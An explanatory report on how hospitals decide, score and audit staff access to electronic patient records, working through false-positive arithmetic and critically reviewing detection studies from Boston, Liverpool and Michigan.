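# Human oversight and explanation of automated decisions on who may read patient records

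## How hospitals decide, score and log access to patient records

An electronic health record holds a patient's diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and clinical notes, and hospital staff can open it from almost any workstation in the building. Each time someone tries to open a record, software makes an access decision. It allows the request, refuses it, restricts what the person can see, or adds a flag to show that the access needs attention. A flag marks a suspicion that has not been confirmed. Many hospitals now rent the login service, the record system or both from cloud suppliers. Some add statistical models that give each login or record access a risk score, a number for how suspicious it looks.

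Hospitals check access because some staff read patient records without a legitimate reason. Health organisations made over 300 reports of this in the year up to 12 November, according to *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. Eastern Eye's *NHS staff accessing patient records* reports that 79 hospital and ambulance trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS) recorded 3,029 incidents in five years, while another 64 trusts gave no precise figure. Both counts are uncertain. At one hospital, all but one of 107 recorded cases involved staff looking at their own records, and the East of England Ambulance Service found legitimate reasons for many of the accesses it had first suspected. Many cases also surface only when a patient complains or a colleague notices something, so the National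 Data Guardian's *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026) describes the true scale as unknown. None of these figures includes staff who were wrongly refused access or accused when they were doing their job.

### Why hospitals open records widely and check afterwards

Many hospitals give some staff almost unrestricted access to patient records and audit what they opened afterwards, rather than trying to work out in advance who needs each record and refusing everybody else. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) describes this arrangement.

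Nobody can write a complete, current list of which staff need which patient records. *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* treated every ward on every day as a separate nursing team. This gave 19,287 teams from 53 wards, staffed by 4,498 different people. An average team had about 16 people working 12-hour shifts. A list of the nurses who may open each patient's record would go out of date at every handover. Doctors, pharmacists, physiotherapists and billing clerks also open records, and hospitals' own lists of who is caring for a patient often miss many of them. Menon and colleagues add that emergency room staff who have never worked together form teams on the spot, and that job titles in a teaching hospital change constantly.

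Wrongly refusing access can also harm patients. The ICO's chief executive, Arnold (2026), opposes snooping by staff in *Curiosity is not an excuse*, but he accepts that patients can arrive in someone's care without warning and that safe care depends on fast access to their information. A nurse who cannot see an allergy or the time of the last dose has to wait, telephone someone or guess. This can harm the patient within minutes, whereas a hospital can still investigate and discipline a snooper a week later.

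However, Menon and colleagues point out that checking afterwards begins when the damage may already have happened. That damage can be serious: the National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, writes of a victim who contacted her after someone misused information from a record to cause deliberate harm. Broad access also helps outsiders. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* describes how an attacker who steals a login gets whatever access the hospital gave its owner.

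So hospitals mix the two approaches, blocking access in advance mainly when a record is especially sensitive. In interviews for *What's the best way to document information concerning psychiatric patients?*, clinicians in Switzerland said that some hospitals let only the doctors treating a psychiatric patient see the file, while others also let in doctors from elsewhere in the hospital, but only through break-glass access. The system first blocks these doctors, who can override the block by stating a reason, and it records the override and the reason for later review.

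In testimony to a federal advisory committee, Epic (2013), a large American developer of record software, argued against asking staff for a reason every time they open a record. Its systems did not capture a purpose with each access. Epic said constant prompts would interrupt staff and might delay care, and that people would soon click the first option on the list, making the data meaningless. It added that software could not reliably infer the purpose from a person's job. A physician looking at laboratory results is probably treating the patient, but could be reviewing a colleague's work, monitoring the quality of the clinic or answering a question about a bill. The manager of a small practice might check patients in during the morning and review charges in the afternoon, under one login. Epic was opposing a proposed rule that would have cost it and its customers money, so its testimony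 is not neutral, but its point that people would click the first option is hard to dispute.

### Permissions by job role

Hospitals usually decide access in advance with role-based access control, which lets everyone in the same job role open the same kinds of record. *Health Information System Role-Based Access Control Current Security Trends and Challenges* (De Carvalho Junior and Bandiera-Paiva, 2018) describes how it fits into three steps. Identification collects a unique name for the user. Authentication checks that the name is theirs, using something they know, have or are, such as a password, a card or a fingerprint. Authorisation then checks the user's permissions against what they want to open.

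Roles are applied at the authorisation step, and one role can inherit permissions from another. In the review's example, cardiologists and rheumatologists both have a resident doctor's permissions and a further set for specialists, and each has some specific to their field. A person can also hold several roles and have the combined permissions. When a member of staff changes job, an administrator only has to change their role. This saves a great deal of work in an organisation with thousands of employees, and largely explains why the method, which dates from 1992, is still so widely used in health care.

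A role describes a job, however, and gives little indication of whether an employee is currently caring for a particular patient. Of the 20 articles that de Carvalho Junior and Bandiera-Paiva reviewed, 17 proposed adaptations, mostly for emergencies, for handing one's access to a colleague, and for access across organisations. The same three gaps appear in *Access Control Development Within the Framework of an IOTA-Based Electronic Medical Record*, from February 2026. Hospitals also do not always use the protections the standard already offers. It includes separation of duties, meaning that no single user can complete a restricted action alone, but one assessment in the review found this missing from all four record systems examined. The reviewers still saw no clear sign that the method was obsolete, and the proposals they collected mostly build on roles rather than replace them.

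### One request, from login to log

What follows uses an invented example. A nurse is covering an unfamiliar ward at night, where one of the patients also works at the hospital. The nurse opens that patient's record before giving the night's medicines.

Her request starts at the identity service, which is often a cloud product. It checks her password and usually a second proof, such as a code on a phone or a smartcard. Single sign-on lets one login open several hospital systems. The service may also compute a risk score from factors such as the device, the location and the time of day. It can let her in, ask for more proof, or refuse and lock the account. At this stage the service has no information about which patient's record she wants, or whether she wants one. A mistaken refusal shuts her out of every connected system.

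The next step is the access policy, the set of rules that compares her role with the record. If the hospital gives all nurses access to all inpatients, she passes. If it limits nurses to their usual wards, the result depends on whether somebody updated the staffing data when she was moved, and at night they may not have. If she fails the check, the policy can refuse her outright or offer break-glass access. NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals* (2026), written for the information governance staff who handle data protection in health organisations, also describes a third option, which is to mask part of the record so that she sees the medicines but not, say, the sexual health notes.

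The record system then fetches the data and displays it. Hospitals sometimes keep the most sensitive material in a separate system with its own restrictions. Separating data is also an ordinary design choice. *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (2026) describes a platform for reading heart traces that keeps clinical recordings in one store, user accounts and case status in another, and logs in a third.

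An audit log records who opened which patient record, when, and from where. Al-Issa, Ottom and Tamrawi (2019), in *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges*, list the questions a standard audit trail should answer: which patients' records did this user open, which users opened this patient's record, and which login attempts failed? The list does not include why the user opened the record. The log can also be incomplete. Epic distinguished deliberate access, where someone looks up a patient, from incidental access, where a patient appears as one line in a long list or report, and its software logged only deliberate access. If a doctor ran a report on hundreds of diabetic patients and then opened one chart, the log would show access to that one patient's record. About the others, the security team would know only that the doctor had run the report.

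Monitoring software reads the log, either live or days later. The simplest kind applies rules. *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record*, a guide for staff at UNC Health in North Carolina, describes software that joins the log to personnel data to find employees who opened the record of a co-worker, relative, neighbour or well-known person. NHS England suggests a similar list and adds records of people who have died, records inactive for more than a year, and unusually high numbers of records opened in a given period. Other software uses anomaly detection, which finds accesses that differ from usual patterns without needing labels for which past accesses were wrong.

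Our nurse will look suspicious under both methods because she opened a colleague's record, which matches a rule, and did so at night on a ward where she has no history, which looks like an anomaly. Many proper accesses in a hospital look like this one. Co-worker rules are common and sound sensible, but Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) observe in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* that researchers had done little to test whether such rules find inappropriate behaviour.

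### Who answers for which part

The hospital's control over this chain depends on what it rents. Al-Issa and colleagues describe three main arrangements. With infrastructure as a service, the hospital rents computing capacity and controls the operating systems, applications and data, while the supplier runs the underlying machines. With platform as a service, the hospital builds its own application on the supplier's servers and controls that application and its data. With software as a service, the hospital uses a finished program on the supplier's platform and may be able to change a few settings.

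When a hospital buys its identity service as finished software, it can decide who has an account and who counts as a nurse, and it can usually set how the service responds to a high score. It cannot change the model that produced the score, and may not be able to find out why the score was high. The hospital can therefore fix an error in role assignment, but the supplier has to fix an error in the scoring model. A nurse who is locked out cannot tell from the screen which kind of error occurred.

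The law does not let a hospital delegate all responsibility for controlling access to patient records. ONC's *Health IT Playbook* explains that US health care providers must have policies that authorise access only when it is appropriate for the user's role. Their business associates, the outside companies that handle patient data for them, must also follow the privacy safeguards. When hospitals share records, the evidence of who read them may be held in several places. If the nurse's hospital runs the login and a regional service holds the record, investigators need both logs to establish what happened. NHS England therefore advises organisations to agree in advance where the logs are, who can see them, how to request them and how a joint investigation would work.

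### How often a flag is right

In automated monitoring of access to patient records, a false positive is a flag on a proper access, and a false negative is an improper access that gets no flag. Sensitivity is the share of improper accesses that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of proper accesses that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged accesses that are improper, and it is the figure that matters to the people who review the flags and the people named in them.

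A hypothetical hospital group has 1,000,000 accesses a day, of which 100 are improper. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Improper | Proper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 90 divided by 10,089, or about 0.9%. More than 99 of every 100 flags are therefore for people who did nothing wrong, even though the detector looks excellent on its other two measures. It wrongly flags only 1% of proper accesses, but there are nearly ten thousand proper accesses for each improper one.

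A more sensitive detector would hardly help, since even catching all 100 improper accesses would raise precision to only about 1%. Higher specificity would help much more. For half the flags to be right, with sensitivity still at 90%, the detector could raise only 90 false alarms a day, which means a specificity of about 99.991%.

The volume of accesses in this example is realistic. Hedda and colleagues describe organisations with one or two part-time reviewers and often more than a million accesses a day. At five minutes a flag (again an illustration), reading each day's 10,089 flags would take about 840 hours. Byrne's interviewees in England also had software that flagged suspicious activity, but often lacked the staff to check the flags.

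Published results can look far better than this. Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, tested simple rules on simulated logs from eight health care providers. The rules caught every anomaly with a precision of about 85%, but 99 of the 500 simulated sessions, about one in five, were anomalies. That precision implies 17 or 18 false alarms among the 401 normal sessions, a specificity of roughly 96%, which is worse than that of the detector in the table. In the illustrative hospital group, the same rules would raise over 40,000 false alarms a day, with a precision of about 0.2%. Hoang's simulation serves its purpose of comparing methods, but a precision figure from a test set does not carry over to a hospital where misuse is thousands of times rarer. According to the survey of earlier work in *Enhancing healthcare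 information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, tests on real logs are rare.

How precise a detector must be depends on what happens to the people it flags. A detector with low precision can still be useful for monitoring. A privacy officer, the employee who reviews audit logs and investigates suspected improper access, can check the most suspicious flags and leave the rest, and the people flagged need not be harmed. If the same detector blocked access automatically, it would refuse 9,999 proper requests a day to stop 90 improper ones.

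### Three questions about one flag

If the monitoring software flags the nurse, people will want to know whether the access was justified, why the software flagged it, and who may overturn the result. They can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Whether the access was justified depends on the reason for access, meaning the clinical or administrative fact behind it. Here that fact is her shift on the ward and the medicines she was about to give. *Doctors given new guidance on how to lawfully access health records* (Pye, 2026) reports that NHS England's guidance treats access for legitimate and appropriate work purposes as lawful. UNC Health applies a similar test. Its privacy office follows up every alert and takes no further action if the access had a work-related purpose. The audit log doesn't record why someone opened a record, so the proof will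 probably be in the staff rota or the medicines chart.

The reason for her score, meaning the inputs that made it high, explains why the software flagged her. If the software uses a rule, the reason is simply that she opened a co-worker's record, but if it uses a model, someone has to work the reason out. Hoang used SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among its inputs, and found that the strongest combination was access outside normal hours by someone from a different provider than the one holding the record. A privacy officer can use such an explanation to decide where to look, but even an entirely accurate one can leave open whether she acted improperly. A colleague who reads the same record out of curiosity, on their own ward at midday, may get a lower score than she does.

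Who may overturn the result depends on which stage of the process produced it. A reviewer needs the information, time and authority to change the outcome, but different people often hold these. NHS England recommends that technical teams supply the logs, information governance staff help assess whether the access was unlawful, and line managers lead any disciplinary process with advice from human resources. Byrne heard that information governance and human resources teams commonly have different priorities when they handle a breach. The manager who moved the nurse to the ward that night could probably resolve the flag in one telephone call, if someone rang to ask. If the identity service had locked her account instead, that call would not restore her access. She would need the supplier, or an administrator with control over the hospital's accounts, to unlock it before the medicines were due.

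## Boston and Liverpool: scoring suspicious access to records

Monitoring software can score risk in two main ways. In supervised scoring, people label a sample of past accesses as proper or improper, and a model learns which features go with each label. Unsupervised scoring uses anomaly detection, which needs no labels. Researchers tried supervised scoring on logs from two Boston hospitals in papers published between 2011 and 2013, and unsupervised scoring on logs from a Liverpool hospital in 2019. These systems are now outdated, but they are still worth studying because the logs were real, whereas the most detailed studies from 2026 used invented ones.

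### Labels from Boston's privacy officers

Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access*, used two months of access logs and other hospital data to extract 26 features that might help identify suspicious accesses. Privacy officers labelled selected accesses, and the team used 1,291 of them to train a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted evidence, and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. The team later added clustering and rules, and asked the officers to label more accesses, which the model helped to choose.

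Menon and colleagues built on this project. Their raw data held 34.1 million accesses at the two hospitals over six months of 2009. Experts had labelled 1,504 of these, marking roughly one as a violation for every seven they marked as safe. The labelled accesses involved 313 users and 319 patients.

Labels were scarce because each one took a lot of work. An officer might make several phone calls, exchange emails, interview the person's supervisor and look through records in separate systems to settle one case. Officers could rarely examine more than a few hundred cases in a review period.

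Each labelled access had 37 features. Nine described the event, and seven described the user, such as whether they were a physician or had an administrative job. Twelve described the patient, such as whether they had visited a clinic within the past week or had VIP status. The last nine described the relation between user and patient, such as whether they shared a surname.

Logistic regression turns such features into a score in two steps:

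z = intercept + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For a yes-or-no feature, x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if absent, and w is its weight. Training adjusts the weights to give labelled violations high scores and labelled safe accesses low scores. The intercept sets the score of an access with none of the features.

The nurse who covers an unfamiliar ward at night and opens a colleague's record can serve as an example. The weights here are invented.

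| Fact added | z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (intercept −4) | −4 | 0.02 |
| The patient is a colleague (+2) | −2 | 0.12 |
| The patient is on another ward (+1.5) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| It is night (+0.5) | 0 | 0.50 |
| The staff rota places her on that ward (−2) | −2 | 0.12 |

Without the rota she scores 0.50, the default cut-off that Menon and colleagues used to separate violations from safe accesses. Adding the rota lowers her score for the same access to 0.12, which is also the score for a nurse who opens a colleague's record on her own ward in the daytime. A hospital could probably spare her more trouble by connecting the rota to the monitoring software than by buying a better model, provided somebody had updated the rota when she moved.

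A score of 0.50 also does not mean an even chance that she did something wrong. In the Boston labels, one access in eight was a violation. If a model learned from such a sample, but only one access in 10,000 was a violation in practice, a score of 0.50 would correspond to a probability of about 7 in 10,000, assuming the sample was otherwise representative.

### Adding who the people are

Logistic regression treats two users with the same features as interchangeable. Menon and colleagues wanted the score to depend on identity as well. They reasoned that someone who has broken the rules before is more likely to do it again, and that a record that attracted snoopers once may attract more. They adapted collaborative filtering, a method from recommendation systems that predicts how a customer will rate a product from earlier ratings by that customer and others. Here a member of staff takes the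 place of the customer, and a patient takes the place of the product:

score = f(w·φ(a) + αᵤ·βₚ + γᵤ + δₚ + μ)

The first term, w·φ(a), is the weighted sum of known features from the logistic model, and μ is the intercept. The terms γᵤ and δₚ adjust for the individual user and patient. The function f, such as the logistic curve, converts the total into a score.

The remaining term, αᵤ·βₚ, combines learned traits of the user with learned traits of the patient. Each set of traits is a short list of numbers that training derives from past labels, and nobody chooses what the numbers represent. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If a user had traits (1, 0.5) and a patient had (2, −1), the term would add 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5 to the total, the same amount that the unfamiliar ward added to the nurse's total.

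Most users and patients have few labels or none, so the researchers grouped similar people and pulled each person's traits towards those of the group. A new cardiologist, for example, would start with the traits typical of cardiologists. The researchers also let traits vary with the situation, because someone who is usually scrupulous may be unreliable with relatives' records.

The personal terms could be unfair in ways that an accuracy figure would not show. A high γᵤ raises the score of every later access by that member of staff, so a mistaken label could keep her under suspicion until someone corrects it and retrains the model. A high δₚ raises the score of everyone who opens that patient's record, including the people treating the patient.

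### How the officers chose their cases

The labels had a serious fault. For each user in the sample, either every labelled access was a violation or none was. Menon and colleagues traced this to the privacy officers' method, which was to pick out suspicious users and then sample those users' accesses. The new model needed a sample of suspicious accesses. Nobody had told the officers to sample that way, since the earlier models ignored identity.

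With labels like these, a model that receives the user's identity can classify every access correctly by memorising which users are suspicious. It sets γᵤ high for those users and low for the rest, and can ignore the details of the access. The researchers therefore removed the user and patient identifiers and kept only the groups. This prevented the most obvious shortcut, but it also meant they could not test the individual traits, the formula's main novelty, on hospital data.

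The table gives their results without the identifiers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen safe access, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across cut-offs. G-mean is the square root of the product of sensitivity and specificity at a cut-off of 0.5.

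| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression with past violations | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Collaborative filtering, groups only | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Collaborative filtering, groups and features | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Collaborative filtering's gain over logistic regression looks small but could matter in practice. At a cut-off that caught nearly all the violations, it reduced the false-alarm rate to less than a quarter of that for logistic regression.

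Removing the identifiers probably did not fix the fault, though. Other features can still reveal who a user is, since some of them, such as job role, stay the same from one access to the next. Users had just under five labelled accesses each on average. The researchers tested their models by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation. They do not describe keeping all of one user's accesses in the same fifth. If they did not do this, a model would often have trained on other accesses by the people in its test, all with the same label as the access it had to score.

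The fourth row of the table fits this suspicion. A model given only the user's and the patient's groups did better than logistic regression with all the features of the access. Menon and colleagues took this as a sign that the groups carry a strong signal. They may well be right, but one would expect the same result if the labels mainly described people.

Even if each user's accesses were kept together, the labelled sample could not be used to test whether a model would pick out one improper access among many proper ones, because no user in it has both kinds. A nurse who looks up a neighbour one afternoon, for example, also opens dozens of records properly that week. The officers also tended to label conspicuous misuse, which is presumably easier to detect than the ordinary kind. Precision would fall sharply outside the labelled sample, because misuse is much rarer in an ordinary log.

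The same paper includes a test with the identities left in, using 1,027,347 labelled file accesses from Amazon, where the fault did not arise. AUROC rose from 0.77 with logistic regression to 0.92 with the full collaborative model, so identity was clearly informative there. However, the Amazon labels recorded whether an employee was allowed to open a file, not whether someone with permission was snooping.

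### What the Boston hospitals did with the scores

Towards the end of the original project, the hospital system used the earlier model's predictions to choose which users to investigate, and imposed sanctions only where it found violations. Menon and colleagues report that one person faced dismissal, while others received warnings and retraining. Some staff had not known that the rules forbade opening relatives' records, and the hospital system ran an education campaign.

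Moving from manual to automated auditing had been the big change for the security officers, so the newer model's extra accuracy did not especially excite them. They now wanted to learn about the pattern of misuse. The researchers gave them a heat map of user groups against patient groups. Patients who had died more than a year earlier stood out as likely victims. One group of users opened more than 200 records a day, and their accesses to those patients' records scored high.

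Staff in clinical jobs mostly scored low, except when they opened the records of VIPs who had recently been in hospital. The exception makes sense because staff may open a VIP's record out of curiosity. But the VIP's doctors and nurses also open it to do their jobs, and a high score for the whole group would cast suspicion on them. The officers would still need to know the reason for each access.

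### Measuring distance from the usual in Liverpool

The Liverpool researchers had no labelled examples to learn from. *Density-Based Outlier Detection for Safeguarding Electronic Patient Record Systems* (Boddy, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,007,727 log entries from one specialist hospital, covering February 2016 to August 2017. Each entry gave the time, user, patient, device, screens opened and number of seconds the record was displayed. The log contained 1,515 users, 72,878 patients, 2,270 devices and 13,722 combinations of screens, which the researchers called routines.

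They used a method called the local outlier factor. It compares how crowded the space is around one point with how crowded it is around that point's neighbours. For users, it worked as follows:

1. Summarise how long records stayed open for each user, with measures such as the mean, the median and the maximum. Ten measures make 45 possible pairs, and each pair places every user as a point on a graph.
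2. For one user, p, find the five nearest points.
3. Measure the distance from p to each neighbour. If p is closer to a neighbour than that neighbour's own fifth-nearest point is, use the larger distance instead. This keeps very small gaps from distorting the result.
4. Divide five by the sum of the five distances to get the density around p.
5. Divide the average density around the five neighbours by the density around p.
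6. Repeat for all 45 pairs and take the mean.

Suppose a user lies at an average distance of 0.3 from her neighbours. The density around her is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. If the density around her neighbours averages 10, her score for that pair is 3. A score near 1 means she is about as close to her neighbours as they are to theirs. Because the comparison is local, staff with similar patterns of use can form their own cluster. This helps when the log does not record job titles.

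The researchers scored patients, devices and routines in the same way and treated any score above 2 as anomalous. They chose that threshold for the experiment. Ten users, 122 patients, 12 devices and 102 routines exceeded it.

An analyst cannot tell from a user's high score which of that person's accesses to examine. Boddy, Hurst and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Density-Based Outlier Detection Model for Privacy in Electronic Patient Record*, therefore gave each log entry the average of its user, patient, device and routine scores. With the same threshold, 145 entries, or 0.014% of the log, counted as anomalous. This percentage reflects the threshold as much as staff behaviour and is not an estimate of how common snooping was.

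### Why an anomaly is not a violation

The highest-ranked entry dates from a Monday afternoon in September 2016. The device, user and patient had ordinary scores of 1.05, 1.09 and 1.08, but the routine scored 13.34, which raised the average of the four to 4.14. The user had opened a combination of four screens, including assessment forms and maternity data, that occurred only twice in the log. The user may have been snooping or doing an unusual clinical task.

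Nine of the ten highest-ranked entries scored high because of the routine, and one because of the patient. Yet Boddy and colleagues had concluded in the companion paper that the routine score was not informative. Users could perform about 100 separate routines, but the log merged them into thousands of combinations that the researchers could not separate. A rare combination could therefore score high even if every screen in it was ordinary.

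Simple averaging caused another problem. The most unusual user in the hospital scored 4.36. If the other three scores were an ordinary 1.05 each, the average for one of that user's accesses would be about 1.88, below the threshold. The most unusual patient scored 9.41, which alone adds 2.35 to the average, enough to exceed the threshold. Every access to this patient's record would count as anomalous, regardless of who opened it or why.

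The scores also depended on how long a record stayed on the screen, which is not always how long someone spent reading it. A doctor who is called away and leaves a record open can look more unusual than a colleague who reads it out of curiosity for 40 seconds. The hospital's information security manager identified six clusters of accesses lasting more than 16,000 seconds, about four and a half hours, as abnormal, but investigators would still have to find out whether anyone was at the computer.

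The Liverpool system would probably not have flagged our nurse. The score took no account of the hour, her usual ward or the fact that the patient was a colleague. Her access would score close to 1 if she used common screens for an ordinary length of time and neither the patient nor the device was unusual. A colleague who did the same out of curiosity would get the same score.

Boddy and colleagues accepted that an outlier is not necessarily malicious, so they proposed that an analyst examine each flagged entry alongside the surrounding log and label it appropriate or inappropriate. The model would then learn from these labels. They left testing with hospital analysts to future work, so the study gives no precision figure for the 145 entries.

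In *Securing electronic health records against insider-threats* (2022), Hurst, Tekinerdogan and colleagues later trained supervised models on data from a British hospital. They labelled the data using density-based methods, including the local outlier factor, and confirmed the anomalous points in verbal consultation. The models learned from the same sort of viewing-time summaries used for the outlier scores, so success in this test mostly means agreeing with the outlier method and is much weaker evidence that the models can find improper access.

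The reported accuracy of their support vector machine, 98.96%, is also only slightly higher than the 98.1% that a program flagging nothing would have scored, because only 107 of the 5,754 test items were anomalies. The support vector machine found 48 of the anomalies, missed 59 and raised one false alarm. The paper's row labels suggest one miss and 59 false alarms instead, and the reported sensitivity of 0.98 matches that reading. But the results for the paper's three models agree on the number of anomalies only if the 59 are misses.

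### Newer models and invented logs

The models have changed considerably since then. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and tries to rebuild the input from that list. If it is trained mostly on normal accesses, it should rebuild familiar patterns well and strange ones badly, so the error can serve as a risk score. A variational autoencoder compresses each access into a range of likely values and draws from that range at random, which helps it model how normal behaviour varies.

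*Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, published in May 2026, applies this method to simulated hospital access logs. The researchers generated 2,000 entries for 50 fictitious users, then expanded the data to 10,500 entries by varying the originals and adding more anomalies. In a test on 2,000 entries, the autoencoder found 106 of 113 anomalies and raised nine false alarms, a precision of 92% and a sensitivity of 94%. Isolation forest, an older method, scored 82% and 80%. The paper gives the autoencoder's AUROC as 0.996 in one place and 0.97 in another.

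These results depend heavily on the anomalies the researchers planted, for example by giving a user an unrelated department or an unusually high number of records. The nurse's night on another ward could look much like one of these anomalies, although she was entitled to be there. The entries also do not identify any patient, so a model trained on them cannot learn to detect when someone opens the record of a colleague, a neighbour or a former partner.

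The threshold would be a problem in a real hospital too. The researchers set it at the 95th percentile of the training errors, so about one access in twenty exceeds it if new accesses resemble the training data. That suits a simulation in which about one entry in twenty is anomalous, but in a real hospital it would flag about the same share however few people were snooping. The researchers acknowledge that simulated logs may be less complex than real ones, and they plan to test the model on de-identified hospital logs and have security specialists check what it flags.

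Results on simulated logs also vary widely between simulations. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, the best precision for anomaly detection was 65.5% and the best sensitivity was 97.7%, but these came from different algorithms. *Mapping Machine Learning–Driven Cybersecurity Solutions in Health Care*, a 2026 review, notes that many studies of neural networks report over 99% accuracy on public datasets under controlled conditions. Those studies cover network attacks and fraudulent emails as well as misuse of records, so their scores are weak evidence of whether software can recognise an employee who reads records out of curiosity.

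*From Simulation to Healthcare*, from May 2026, describes software that instead looks for signs of an attacker or a bot, such as a large number of requests in a short time. It learns normal use from health record logs and combines outlier detection with supervised models. A thief copying thousands of records might well trigger it, but an employee who opens one record would not stand out by volume.

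Hoang criticises the Boston work for using data from a single site and for leaving out context such as the time of day and the user's organisation. The user's organisation matters now that hospitals share records, and Hoang's own simulation includes it. The criticism about time is less fair to Menon and colleagues, whose user groups separate clinical staff who opened records during clinical hours from those who opened them outside those hours.

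## Michigan: finding the reason for each access

Hospital databases often contain the fact that justifies an access, such as an appointment, a prescription or an X-ray request. The Michigan software described in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) looks for this reason by searching the hospital's data for a path that links the employee who opened a record to the patient. If it finds one, the access counts as explained, and the privacy officer can skip it. The Boston and Liverpool models instead scored how suspicious an access looked.

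Fabbri and LeFevre had patients in mind first. In 2011 the US government proposed letting patients get the names of everyone who had opened their electronic records. A patient reading such a list would recognize her own doctor, but probably not the intake nurse or the radiologist. Fabbri and LeFevre wanted to add a short explanation beside each name, for example that the radiologist had reviewed her X-rays for her doctor. This would also help privacy officers, who could concentrate on the accesses the software couldn't explain.

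### Explanation templates

Each entry in the Michigan log gave the time, the user, the patient and the action, such as viewing laboratory reports. An explanation template is a database query that can explain many entries of the same kind. It has to form an unbroken path from the patient in a log entry, through other tables, to the user in the same entry. The simplest example runs like this:

patient in the log → patient in the appointments table → doctor for that appointment → user in the log

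If the doctor is also the user who opened the record, the software fills in a sentence such as "Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave on 1 January". A longer template continues from the doctor to the doctor's department, then to another employee there. This would explain why one of Dr Dave's colleagues opened the record. A template must link Alice to the employee who opened her record, because an appointment alone explains why someone opened it but not why this employee did. The result is always yes or no, because Fabbri and LeFevre considered probabilities hard to interpret.

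Writing templates by hand is slow, and a single administrator may not know every reason why staff open records. The software therefore mines the data for common ones:

1. Start from the patient in the log and follow each permitted link to another table.
2. Count how many log entries match the path so far, and drop the path if it matches too few (under 1% in the Michigan tests).
3. Add one more link to each remaining path and count again.
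4. Save a path as a template when it reaches the user who opened the record.
5. Stop at a maximum length.

Dropping rare paths early loses no common ones, because an extra link can only reduce the number of matches. The researchers also limited each path to three tables and let it cross between tables only where the database defined a link or an administrator had allowed one. Six days of accesses produced 277 templates: 11 with two links, 241 with three and 25 with four.

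The templates are few enough for an administrator to read and approve, as Fabbri and LeFevre intended. The University of Michigan's patent, *System for explanation-based auditing of medical records data*, also covers software that applies the templates without human approval. This would remove the only human check that most accesses get. One template can clear thousands of accesses, and the algorithm picks templates because they are common, though a common reason is not necessarily a proper one. If staff often snooped on patients who happened to have appointments in their own department, those accesses would make the algorithm more likely to pick the appointment template.

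### Working out who works together

Appointment tables usually list the doctor but not the nurse. Department codes did not solve this problem well, because Michigan gave doctors and nurses on the same team different codes, such as Pediatrics and Nursing-Pediatrics. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore inferred collaborative groups from the log, assuming that people who open the same records probably work together.

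The strength of the link between two employees is a sum over the patients whose records both opened. If n people opened a patient's record, that patient adds 1/n² to the link between each pair of them. Suppose a doctor, a nurse and a clerk all opened one record, and only the doctor and the nurse opened another. The link between the doctor and the nurse is 1/9 + 1/4, or about 0.36, while the link between the doctor and the clerk is 1/9, or about 0.11.

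This arithmetic gives some protection against snooping by crowds. If 100 employees open a celebrity's record, that adds only 1/10,000 to the link between any two of them, so they will hardly look like a team. But two friends who keep looking up the same little-used records would look like a team.

A clustering algorithm then divides the staff into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them, and splits those groups into smaller ones. At Michigan this gave 33 broad groups. One clearly matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care and included medical students who were on rotation there that week. Students change rotations, so a hospital has to rebuild the groups regularly, or the software will keep linking students to patients on their old ward.

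### What the 94% figure means

The log covered one week at the University of Michigan Health System and held about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. The researchers joined it to about 51,000 appointments, 3,000 visits and 76,000 documents, and later to laboratory, medication and radiology records. They built the groups from the first six days and tested them on the seventh. The software explained over 94% of that day's accesses.

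Most of that figure comes from repeat accesses, which counted as explained because the same employee had opened the same record before. The week's 4.5 million accesses involved only about 500,000 different pairs of user and patient, so roughly 4 million of them, or 89%, were repeats. Having opened a record yesterday is a weak reason for opening it today. An employee who snoops on the same neighbour every day would leave only one unexplained access for the privacy officer to notice, because the software would count all the later ones as explained.

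First accesses are therefore the better test. Over the whole week, the basic templates for appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first accesses. The results for the seventh day show that more data and longer paths helped a great deal.

| What the software could use | First accesses explained |
|---|---|
| Two-link paths through appointments, visits and documents | 13% |
| Two-link paths, with laboratory, medication and radiology data added | 34% |
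| Three-link paths | 51% |
| Four-link paths, using collaborative groups | 73% |

However, a hospital can raise this percentage by accepting weaker links. When the researchers treated the entire staff as one group, appointments, visits and documents alone explained 81% of first accesses, because every employee then counted as a colleague of whoever was seeing the patient.

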